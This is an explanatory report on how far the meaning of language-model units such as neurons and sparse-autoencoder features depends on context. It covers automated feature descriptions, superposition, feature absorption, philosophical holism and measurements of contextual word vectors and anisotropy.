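# How far the meaning of a language model's internal units depends on context, and what this does to descriptions of them

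## What a unit is, and what a description of it claims

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. To do this it computes a very large number of intermediate values, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those values stand for. Much of this research produces catalogues that pair each internal quantity with a short English phrase, such as "days of the week". People use these catalogues to monitor a model, to trace how it arrived at an answer, or to choose which quantity to increase to change its behaviour. The phrase usually comes without conditions, so it is supposed to hold in a poem, a court filing, a Python script and the fortieth turn of a conversation, but whether it does is an empirical question.

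A *unit* is any single internal quantity that researchers describe: a neuron, a direction, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A unit's *activation* is its value at one point in the text, and the unit *fires* when that value is clearly above its resting level. *Context* means everything around that point, including the preceding text, the kind of document, the task and the conversation so far.

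### From text to logits

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. The usual description of this process comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. GPT-2 small, one of the models studied in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), has a stream of 768 numbers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers.

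A layer has two parts. Attention copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. The feed-forward block, which contains the neurons, then works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron as a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the stream and one that the neuron writes to it. The model multiplies the stream by the first vector entry by entry, sums the products (a dot product), and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum to get the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds the second vector, scaled by the activation, to the stream.

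At the token "Tuesday", the stream holds information about that token and whatever attention has brought over from earlier text. A neuron in a middle layer reads both, so its activation depends on context by design. The open question is whether the *rule* linking a unit to its meaning stays the same across contexts.

A direction is any vector with as many entries as the stream, and a dot product measures how much of it the stream contains. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix called the unembedding to get a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and the multiplication is linear, each vector that a component wrote to the stream adds a separate amount to every logit, if we ignore a rescaling step.

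### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons make awkward units. In a small one-layer model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like that is *polysemantic*: it responds to several unrelated things. The usual suspect is superposition, the packing of more concepts into a layer than it has neurons. Their remedy was a second, much smaller network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

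$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The first equation is the encoder, which computes $f_i(x)$, the activation of feature $i$. $W_e$ is a matrix with one row per dictionary entry, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are fixed offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second equation rebuilds the vector by adding up the decoder directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation. Training rewards an accurate copy $\hat{x}$ and penalises large activations, so that most features are zero on any given token. The dictionary is much longer than the vector. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, for example, uses about 32,000 features for GPT-2's 768 numbers. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe the activation as how much of a feature the input uses, and the decoder direction as what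 the feature writes.

In a toy example, the stream has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder rows equal the directions, $b_d$ is zero, and every entry of $b_e$ is −0.1. At the token "Tuesday" in some sentence, the stream is (2.1, 1.0). The three features are 2.0, 0.9 and −2.16 before the ReLU, and 2.0, 0.9 and 0 after it. The rebuilt vector is 2.0 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (2.0, 0.9), which is close but not equal to the original.

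A catalogue might list the first of these features, which we can call unit K, as "days of the week". If different earlier text had left the stream at (0.05, 1.0), K's value would have been −0.05 before the ReLU and zero after it, even though the token would still be "Tuesday".

K also writes to the stream. Suppose the unembedding vector for the token "morning" is (0.8, 0.1). Its dot product with K's direction is 0.8, so at an activation of 2.0 K adds 1.6 to the logit of "morning", which multiplies the odds of "morning" against an unaffected token by about five. This is only the direct effect. Any later layers also read what K wrote, together with everything else in the stream, so their response to it can vary even though K's direction is fixed.

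### How a unit gets its description

To describe a unit automatically, researchers usually collect the texts on which it fires most, show them to a language model, and keep the model's short summary. The approach dates from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 described each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. Most automated work since then builds on this method, according to *Circuit Insights* (2025).

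Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) detail a version for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the model over 10 million tokens of web text in batches of 256 tokens and recorded when each feature fired. For each feature, they took 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired and how strongly, and asked a larger model (Llama 3.1 70B) what the passages had in common. At that setting, a million features cost about 200 dollars to describe. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates that the resulting phrase is typically 10 to 20 tokens long. For K, the passages might include "we moved the call to Tuesday" and "closed on Sundays", and "days of the week" would be a sensible answer.

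This procedure can lose context at several points, starting with the choice of passages. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when one examines only the texts that activate them most strongly, and that their other meanings appear at weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions from top passages alone tend to be crisp but miss much of what the feature does, while descriptions from passages spread evenly over all activation strengths can be too vague to mean anything. Short passages also leave out context, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on more than 32 tokens. If K behaved differently inside contracts, and the only sign of a contract were a heading 500 tokens earlier, the explainer's input would not include the heading. With batches of 256 tokens, neither would the input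 to the model under study. A 15-token description also has little room for exceptions.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the strictest reading of a description such as "days of the week". It treats the description as a set of strings and reads it as the claim that the unit fires on all and only the strings in that set. The description is wrong if K fails to fire on "Thursday" or fires on "pizza". Membership in the set depends on the string alone, so "Tuesday" belongs to it whether it appears in a diary or in a spreadsheet formula. Read this way, "days of the week" is a *context-free description*, one that makes the same claim about the unit in every context.

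To be workable, this reading has to tolerate some error. Hardly any unit fires on all and only the members of a tidy category, and nobody who writes "days of the week" thinks one does. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature for Arabic script that is about as clean as features get, yet only 81% of the tokens on which it fires are Arabic, and it sometimes doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", where a different feature fires instead. Tolerating such errors is harmless only if they are scattered. A description of K that is right 90% of the time could be wrong on about one token in ten in every kind of text, or it could be right in all prose and wrong in all code, and the average would be the same.

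### Three things "meaning" can stand for

The recipe is based on what makes a unit fire, which is the unit's *input-side meaning*. For K, this is weekday names. A unit's *output-side meaning* is the effect its firing has on the model's later computation and output. When K fires, it makes "morning" and similar words more likely.

The inputs that activate a unit often differ in meaning from the outputs it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about business competition and, when amplified, promotes the concept of war. The feature makes sense only when the two are combined, as in trade wars and bidding wars. Paulo and colleagues report a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Such cases seem to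 be common. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives separate descriptions of the two ends of SAE features, and where both descriptions were reliable, the ends failed to match in 70.7% of features. One such feature fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". These mismatches do not by themselves show that either end changes with context, but they do mean that a catalogue compiled from top passages omits the output end, which a reader may also want to know about. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation of its own method. A neuron that fires on full stops, for example, could be signalling that a capital letter comes next, or adding one to a count of sentences.

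A third candidate is the *tracked property*, the fact about the text or the world with which the activation correlates. K might fire mostly where the text sets an appointment. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes representation as information, where an internal state correlates with some state of the world, from representation as used, where that internal state has a causal role in what the system does. A state can carry information that nothing downstream uses. It can also correlate with several things at once. In the survey's example, a cell in the visual cortex responds to a bright patch beside a dark one, and by the standard of correlation it represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture. K likewise correlates with appointments, opening hours and the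 word "on", because weekday names tend to occur with all three.

Any one of the three can change while the other two stay the same. Suppose K fires on weekday names in letters and on the numbers 0 to 6 in calendar software, and pushes towards times of day in both. Then its input side has changed and its output side has not. K could instead fire on weekday names everywhere, while in railway timetables the later layers turn its contribution into a push towards digits. Or both sides could stay the same while the texts differ. If K's firing goes with a real appointment in office email but not in a novel, an appointment detector based on K would work on the email and fail on the novel. Bricken and colleagues ask that a good feature's firing conditions and downstream effects both be interpretable, and that the two be consistent. That is reasonable, though a unit could meet this standard in one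 kind of text and fail it in another.

### Several meanings, or one meaning per context

*Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's plain-language summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, discusses the neuron that responds to citations and Korean text, and says its activation "can mean different things in different contexts". This phrase covers two situations that need different descriptions. K can again serve as an example, with closing brackets as its second trigger.

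| | In prose, K fires on | In code, K fires on |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | weekdays | weekdays |
| Several meanings | weekdays or closing brackets | weekdays or closing brackets |
| Conditional meaning | weekdays | closing brackets |

If K has several meanings, the description "days of the week" is incomplete, and "days of the week or closing brackets" corrects it without mentioning context. If K has a conditional meaning, the longer description introduces new errors, because it predicts that K will fire on a closing bracket in a novel and on "Tuesday" in a code comment, and K fires on neither. A correct description has to say that K fires on days of the week in prose and on closing brackets in code.

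The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary text. Closing brackets turn up mostly in code and weekday names mostly in prose, so both versions of K would yield nearly the same list of top passages and very likely the same description. To separate them, someone has to look for the rare combinations, brackets in prose and weekday names in code. Bricken and colleagues' neuron is even harder to classify. Korean text is both what the neuron fires on and the context in which it fires, so a list of triggers cannot settle whether to describe Korean as the trigger or the context.

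Both situations differ from what linguists call polysemy, a property of words that have several related senses. "Day", for example, can mean twenty-four hours or the hours of light. A unit that fires on "day" only in the second sense has a single meaning, even though the word has two. Its activation depends on context, because context determines which sense is meant, but the rule for when it fires stays the same. The same is true of a feature that Bricken and colleagues found for the word "the" in mathematical writing. One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. A description such as "'the' in mathematics" names a context but can still be true of its unit everywhere, because it correctly predicts that the unit will not fire outside mathematics.

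Researchers check descriptions before they publish them, most often with a simulation score, which measures how well a language model can predict the activations from the description alone. OpenAI cautioned from the start that a description with a high score could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it records a correlation. Zhang and Wang give the hypothetical case of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of test passages will probably contain neither, so a check of whether the feature fired would have no positive examples. A conditional unit is even harder to test, because the passages must contain the trigger in the unusual setting. A context-free description claims that one rule holds in all contexts, which raises the questions of when that claim is false and whether the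 usual tests would detect it.

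## Theoretical reasons for and against context-dependent meaning

Superposition is one reason to doubt that each unit follows the same rule in every context. The standard account of it dates from 2022 and became the main argument for training sparse autoencoders.

### More concepts than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data. Each input was a list of numbers, one per concept. (Their word for a concept is "feature", which in this field also means an entry in an SAE's dictionary.) With a set probability a concept was absent and its number was zero; otherwise the number was a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tried to rebuild it:

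$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stands for one concept, and $b$ is a list of offsets. With five concepts and only two dimensions, the number of concepts the network stored depended on how rare they were. When they were common, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When all five were equally important and each was present only 5% of the time, the network stored more concepts than it had dimensions, which is called superposition, and the five directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

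Superposition causes interference between concepts. In a pentagon of unit vectors, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and directions further apart have one of −0.81. If one concept is present at strength 1, the readout is also 0.31 for each neighbour, which a negative offset can remove, and −0.81 for the other two, which the ReLU removes. Two concepts are harder to read out at once. If two non-neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, the readout before the offset is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent concept between them. Superposition is useful when concepts are rare because two are then rarely present together. *Toy Models* only demonstrates this, while *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) aims to prove how large the gain is in the same kind of network.

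Not every concept has to share. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the share of a dimension that concept $i$ gets as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the direction for that concept. A concept at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5. In their own toy model, which computes a weighted sum of squares, the most important concepts get a whole dimension, the least important get nothing, and those in between share. With six concepts and three neurons, for instance, a concept that matters at least 2.5 times as much as each of the others always gets a dimension to itself.

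Elhage and colleagues also found that many of the neurons representing several concepts in their toy networks had one primary concept with a large weight and a few secondary ones with small weights, so nearly all of the strongest activations came from the primary concept. This would explain why, as Bricken and colleagues warned, neurons seem more specific to one concept when one examines only the passages that activate them most. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways this can happen. In the simplest, the concepts are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons, so every neuron responds slightly to several concepts.

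Superposition alone predicts that units have several meanings, rather than meanings that depend on context. A neuron that serves both weekday names and closing brackets should respond to either wherever it occurs. Interference adds a weaker kind of dependence on context, since the same concept at the same strength can read 1 when it occurs alone and 0.19 when it occurs with certain other concepts.

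### What a sparse autoencoder can recover

Elhage and colleagues suggested, as one solution, finding the directions after training and using them to unfold the activations into those of a larger network without interference. SAEs are an attempt to do this, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning. A complete list of features would also support general claims about a model, for example that no feature for deceptive behaviour is involved in a certain computation. Such a claim is much less useful if a feature that means deception in one document means something else in another.

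How closely a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature tracks its concept can depend on which other concepts are present. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the best weights for a simplified SAE with no offsets and no sparsity penalty. Under the paper's assumptions about how concepts share dimensions, the best encoder reads each concept along the direction that stores it, so it also picks up interference from other concepts stored in the same dimensions. In one example, the model stores three concepts in two numbers. The first concept has its own number, while the second and third share the other with opposite signs. If the concepts' true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE's three features read 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest concept therefore looks weak, and the next strongest is missing. Without the third concept,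 the second feature would have read the correct 1.0. Someone checking the second feature's description would therefore find texts where its concept is strong but the feature barely responds, even though the feature's direction is exactly right.

In Cui and colleagues' theory, an SAE recovers concepts exactly when they are so rare that only one is present at a time. Real tokens carry several concepts at once. For example, "Tuesday" is a weekday, a capitalised noun and perhaps part of an appointment. But concepts interfere only if their directions overlap, and Scherlis and colleagues found that efficient arrangements sort concepts into blocks with no interference between blocks. An SAE could therefore still recover weekday names exactly if the other concepts in their block hardly ever occur alongside them. Cui and colleagues may be right to conclude that full separation is impossible at realistic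 levels of sparsity, but nobody can observe the true concepts of a large model, so nobody knows how often concepts in the same block occur together.

A second limit comes from the SAE's own training objective. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove that if the best SAE on a given budget mixes concepts, then an SAE with pure features has to let more features fire per token or copy the activations less accurately. Their smallest case has three concepts, A, B and C, and a dictionary with room for two features. One option is a pure feature for B and another for C. The alternative replaces the feature for B with a merged one that writes A and B together. When both features may fire at once, merging gives the lower error exactly when

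$$p_{AB} + p_{ABC} > p_B + p_{BC}$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A and B are present and C is not, and so on. In words, merging wins if B occurs with A more often than without it. Even in a larger dictionary, a merged feature has the advantage that it represents both concepts while only one feature fires. Mencattini and colleagues also started a small SAE with nearly pure features, and training turned them into mixtures because that lowered the error.

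Suppose A is an appointment and B is a weekday name. An SAE trained mainly on office email might merge the two into one feature, which "weekday appointments" would describe well on more office email. In a novel, the feature could fire on "Tuesday" and indicate an appointment that the text doesn't mention. The feature follows a single rule, but that rule suits only texts in which the two concepts occur together as they did in the training data. The proof makes strong simplifying assumptions, including that concepts are either fully on or fully off and that their directions are all at right angles. It therefore shows that merging can be optimal, but not how common merging is in real SAEs.

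Some systematic errors in descriptions do not depend on context. The philosopher Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the example of an SAE with one feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily". Because training favours one active feature over two, the general feature may come to mean women's names other than "Lily". Researchers call this absorption. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that changing the SAE's size or sparsity does not fix the problem. Adding a context to the label "women's names" would not correct it, because it is wrong about "Lily" in every kind of text.

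### Why a fixed direction can have varying effects

Even a perfectly pure feature can do different things in different texts, because its effect on the output passes through all the later layers. Let $h$ be the stream where the feature writes to it, $F_c(h)$ the stream after the last layer in context $c$, and $W$ from here on the unembedding matrix. If we again ignore the final rescaling step, the logits are $W F_c(h)$. Removing a feature with activation $z$ and direction $d$ changes them by

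$$\Delta_c = W\big(F_c(h - zd) - F_c(h)\big) \approx -z\, W J_c\, d$$

The matrix $J_c$ holds the local derivatives of the later layers, which measure how fast each number in the final stream changes when a number in $h$ changes slightly. The approximation is first-order and gets worse as $z$ grows. $W$ and $d$ are the same in every context, but $J_c$ varies because the rest of the text determines the attention weights and which later neurons are active.

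Since every layer adds its result to the stream, $J_c$ equals the identity matrix plus a matrix $A_c$ for everything the later layers do, which gives

$$\Delta_c \approx -z\,Wd \;-\; z\,W A_c\, d$$

The first term is the direct effect, such as K's push towards "morning", and it has the same direction in every context. All the variation in direction comes from the second term. After the last layer $A_c$ is zero, so the effect of a feature there can vary only in strength, while the effect of a feature in an early layer can also vary greatly in direction.

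A case with two dimensions shows how large the variation can be. Let K have direction (1, 0) and activation 2, and let $W$ be the identity, so that the first number in the final stream is the logit of "noon" and the second is the logit of "7". In a letter the later layers leave K's direction alone, and in a railway timetable they swap the two axes:

$$J_{\text{letter}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{timetable}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

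Removing K changes the logits by (−2, 0) in the letter and by (0, −2) in the timetable. The cosine similarity between these two effects is zero, even though K's activation and direction are the same in both texts.

One later neuron can change K's effect in the same way, without a contrived-looking swap of axes. Suppose the stream also carries a signal $t$ that is 1 in timetables and 0 elsewhere, and that a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + 10t - 10)$ and writes the result along (−1, 1). As long as $h_1$ stays between 0 and 10, the neuron's activation is 0 in letters and $h_1$ in timetables. In timetables it therefore moves all of $h_1$ from the first number to the second, so K's contribution ends up on "7".

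Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, also argue that in SAEs in general, the decoder direction fixes the immediate change but not how attention and later neurons pass it on. When they removed features in many contexts, the effects rarely all pointed the same way. Zhang and Wang add that even when a feature meets all their criteria, its causal role depends on how later layers use it in a particular context. Researchers can avoid the problem by explaining one prompt at a time, since a single prompt has a single $J_c$. But Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that moving from such explanations to general claims about a model is also difficult because superposition affects the weights too, and some apparent connections between features are only interference.

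### The case for stable features

This does not prove that K has two meanings. A defender of context-free descriptions can say that K's own contribution never changed, and that the later layers respond to it differently because they also respond to everything else in the stream. A smoke alarm likewise indicates smoke whether people respond by leaving the building or by opening a kitchen window.

The same reasoning explains how a word's meaning can shift with context. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the lion is not dangerous. On what Grindrod calls the feature composition view, the model represents the toy by removing features such as *ferocious* and *large* from "lion" and adding *cuddly* and *soft*. The representation of "lion" differs between the toyshop and the savannah because different features are active, but *ferocious* means the same in both. If this is right, context-free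 descriptions of features predict that word meanings will depend on context, so this dependence is not evidence against them.

Training gives some reason to expect stable features. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a model that also handles images and may receive photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge from any angle and in any light. Predicting the text that follows requires recognizing the same bridge in all of them, so a single internal representation that they all activate is useful. Anthropic's researchers found a feature of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet. Later layers also read the residual stream with fixed weights, so a direction whose meaning changed with context would be useless to any layer without access to that context. The SAE method assumes stability, because it applies one encoder and one set of directions at every position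 in a text.

The SAE rebuilds the activation by adding up features, which shows that features are parts of a vector but not that they are parts of a word's meaning. Grindrod illustrates this with an analogy. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many columns would be identical and many different words could be reassembled from them, but no column would be a piece of a word's meaning. Whether features are parts of a meaning depends on what they respond to and what they do.

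Grindrod therefore looks at an actual case, the word "growing" in the passage near the start of *Moby-Dick* where the narrator finds himself growing grim about the mouth. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, four features contribute noticeably:

| Feature, by its human label | Activation, as % of its maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow" / "grown" | 45.44 |
| Words predicting me/myself/I | 15.02 |
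| Word endings with "-ing" | 12.43 |
| Physical or body-related verbs | 8.29 |

The list partly supports the defence. Separate features carry the information from the surrounding sentence, that the speaker is talking about himself and about a part of his body, and the "grow" feature stays the same. However, the automatic description of the last feature, physical actions involving force or effort, doesn't fit the sentence. Based on the passages that activate this feature most strongly, Grindrod thought it instead fires on verbs that go with body parts, as in "his knees flexed".

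The list is less convincing as a breakdown of meaning. The first feature already covers most of the meaning, so the others add little. Grindrod connects this with an old objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor that if the meaning of "red" is *colour* plus something else, the something else already picks out red, and *colour* is redundant. In the sentence, "growing" also means "becoming", a sense missing from all four labels. According to its automatic description, the "grow" feature even fires more strongly when something literally increases in size. This is a single word in a one-layer model, and Grindrod chose it because so few features were active, which should have favoured the composition view.

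Larger dictionaries are not obviously a good defence of that view. A small SAE might have the features *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*. A larger one can learn *blue square* and *red circle* instead, so that one feature is active rather than two. Each new feature has a precise and stable meaning, but this is because it includes the context, as with the hundred or so features for "the". With enough features, almost any unit could be made to look context-free, so the defence is only substantial if it limits the number of features.

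### Parts and wholes

Grindrod's position is a form of holism, the view that an expression's meaning depends partly on its relations to other expressions. Language models place words with similar meanings close together. Two models may have different numbers of dimensions and still capture the same meaning for "king", as long as the word has the same neighbours in both. On this account, the meaning depends on the word's relations to other words rather than on its location. A catalogue of separately labelled features suggests the opposite view, atomism, on which each item would keep its meaning whatever the others meant.

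Grindrod concludes that the composition view is "not currently plausible" and proposes to treat features as meaningful items on a par with words, inside the same network of similarities. A network needs separate nodes, but there is always another direction between any two, so the proposal works only if features are countable. To support this, Grindrod relies on the intuition that nothing meaningful lies halfway between a feature for salt and a feature for air conditioning. The argument seems weakest here, because the dispute is about how the model's space works rather than our intuitions about it.

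Even if this holism is correct, it does not imply that a unit's meaning changes from one text to the next, because the whole is the network of relations that the model has learned, and that network is the same whatever the model reads. Holism does pose a problem for describing features one by one. In absorption, for example, whether a feature means all women's names or all except "Lily" depends on whether the dictionary also has a feature for "Lily". Holism would imply context-dependence only if the whole were everything active at the moment, and the argument would then depend on how $J_c$ behaves.

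### A constant rule with varying results

The philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between the *content* and the *character* of words such as "I" helps to identify what stays constant across contexts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, Fred and Wilma each utter "I am female" and thereby say different things. The content of "I" is Fred in one case and Wilma in the other, but its character, the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, is the same in both. Kaplan was writing about language. The comparison with a model's units is this report's own, and interpretability researchers do not seem to use it.

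A unit's character would be the rule that takes a context and returns the unit's effect there, and its content would be that effect. Hoang and colleagues make a similar distinction between two kinds of feature. A *value-like* feature is tied to fixed information, such as facts about Paris. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation, such as copying whatever word followed the same phrase earlier in the text. Because the copied word changes with the prompt, a list of the words that such a feature promotes would look like a jumble, but the description "copies the word that followed this phrase earlier" could be true of it in every context.

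K may be a similar case. Its effects in the letter and the timetable have a cosine of zero, but both fit the rule "promotes times of day, written as this document writes them". A context-free description can therefore be false of K's contents but true of its character. Showing that K's effects vary is not enough to refute such a description unless we also know which of the two it describes.

This defence is easy to overuse. Any behaviour is some function of context, so every unit has a constant character in a trivial sense, even one that fires on weekday names in prose and on closing brackets in code. The rule for "I" is informative because it is short and gives the right answer for speakers we have never met. To be informative, a rule for a unit would also have to be short and correctly predict the unit's behaviour in kinds of text that the rule's author had not examined.

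## Measurements of how word representations change with context

Nobody can look up the rule a unit follows, so much of the evidence on context concerns the whole vector that a model computes for a word, which is easier to measure. If "Tuesday" had exactly the same vector in a diary and in a timetable, every unit would have the same activation in both.

The founding study, Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), examined whether language models compute a new vector for a word in every sentence or choose from a small stock of vectors, one per sense. It covered three early models: ELMo, a recurrent network with two layers above its input; BERT, a 12-layer transformer that reads the text on both sides of a word; and GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer that reads only the text before it. The sentences came from a collection in which the same words recur in different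 settings, such as a dog running on a road and a dog trying to get at some bacon. Ethayarajh kept only words that appeared in at least five different contexts.

### Three measures

All three measures compare directions. The first two use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If a word $w$ occurs in $n$ contexts and has the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ at some layer, its *self-similarity* is the mean cosine over all pairs:

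$$\mathrm{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(h_j, h_k)$$

*Intra-sentence similarity* is the mean cosine between each word's vector in a sentence and the average of the sentence's word vectors. If self-similarity is low and intra-sentence similarity is high, the model has adapted the word vectors to the sentence by making them similar to each other. The third measure, *maximum explainable variance*, estimates how well one fixed vector could replace all of a word's vectors. If those vectors are stacked into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, the measure is $\sigma_1^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$, the share of the variance explained by the best single direction.

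These numbers mean little without a baseline. If two random words have a mean cosine of 0.99, then occurrences of a word with a self-similarity of 0.95 are less alike than unrelated words. The tendency of all vectors to point in similar directions is called *anisotropy*. Ethayarajh corrected for it by calculating each measure for randomly chosen words at the same layer and subtracting the result.

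After this correction, self-similarity fell from the lower layers to the higher ones in all three models. It was 1.0 in ELMo's input layer, where each word has a single vector, and close to 0 in GPT-2's last layer. Intra-sentence similarity rose with depth in ELMo and mostly fell in BERT, though in both it stayed above 0.20 in all layers but one. In most layers of GPT-2 it was about 0, so the vectors of words in the same sentence were no more alike than those of random words. In every layer of every model, a single direction explained on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors.

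Ethayarajh concluded that the models do not assign each use of a word a vector from a finite list of senses. The most direct support is that the function words "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities despite having few senses. This suggests that how much a word's vector varies depends more on the variety of its contexts than on its number of senses.

### The effect of a shared offset

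Cosine similarity reflects anything two vectors have in common. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and squared lengths of 101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. Both contain the offset (10, 0, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

Subtracting a baseline from the cosine is a weaker correction than subtracting the offset from the vectors. Suppose (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0.8, 0.6) represent "dog" in two different sentences, where the 10 is the offset. Without the offset, their cosine is 0.8, so most of the representation carries over. With the offset, their cosine is 0.998. If unrelated words have a mean cosine of 0.990, the adjusted self-similarity is 0.998 − 0.990 = 0.008, which looks as if nothing carries over on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 1.

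The baseline in real models can be large. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured it on 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia:

| Layer | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

Since identical vectors have a cosine of 1, adjusted self-similarity cannot exceed 1 minus the baseline. In GPT-2's last layer that ceiling is about 0.11, so the correction accounts for much of the apparent loss of word identity. When Timkey and van Schijndel instead deleted the five coordinates that contributed most to the baseline, self-similarity was high in every layer of all four models they tested, including BERT and GPT-2. The finding that upper layers are extremely context-specific therefore depends heavily on which correction is used.

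The 5% figure is also doubtful. For vectors of equal length, the share explained by the best single direction cannot be lower than their mean cosine, because their average direction alone explains at least that much. Random words in BERT's eleventh layer have a mean cosine of 0.51, and occurrences of the same word are more alike than that. Yet Ethayarajh reports values under 5% for BERT even before the adjustment. Most likely, the software first subtracted the word's average vector, as principal component analysis normally does. The figure would then describe how the vectors scatter around their average, and would be little evidence of how well a fixed vector could replace them. Consistent with this, the same study found that fixed vectors built from BERT's first layer agreed with human ratings of word similarity better than GloVe, a standard set of fixed vectors, did, with correlations of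 0.32 and 0.19 respectively on one benchmark.

### What anisotropy consists of

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so one can calculate each coordinate's contribution. Timkey and van Schijndel found that between one and five "rogue" coordinates out of 768 dominated the total. In GPT-2's last layer, a single coordinate supplied 76% of the mean cosine between random tokens, and the top three supplied 97%. The most extreme case was XLNet, another transformer, where one coordinate supplied more than 99% in the layer below the last. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. After they deleted five coordinates, the mean cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. On this account, anisotropy is a property of a few coordinates rather than of the whole space.

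These rogue coordinates also affect which tokens look similar. When one coordinate was removed from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosine similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. The rogue coordinates reacted strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, which have little to do with word meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the models' similarities closer to human ratings in almost every layer, and the last layers then matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones.

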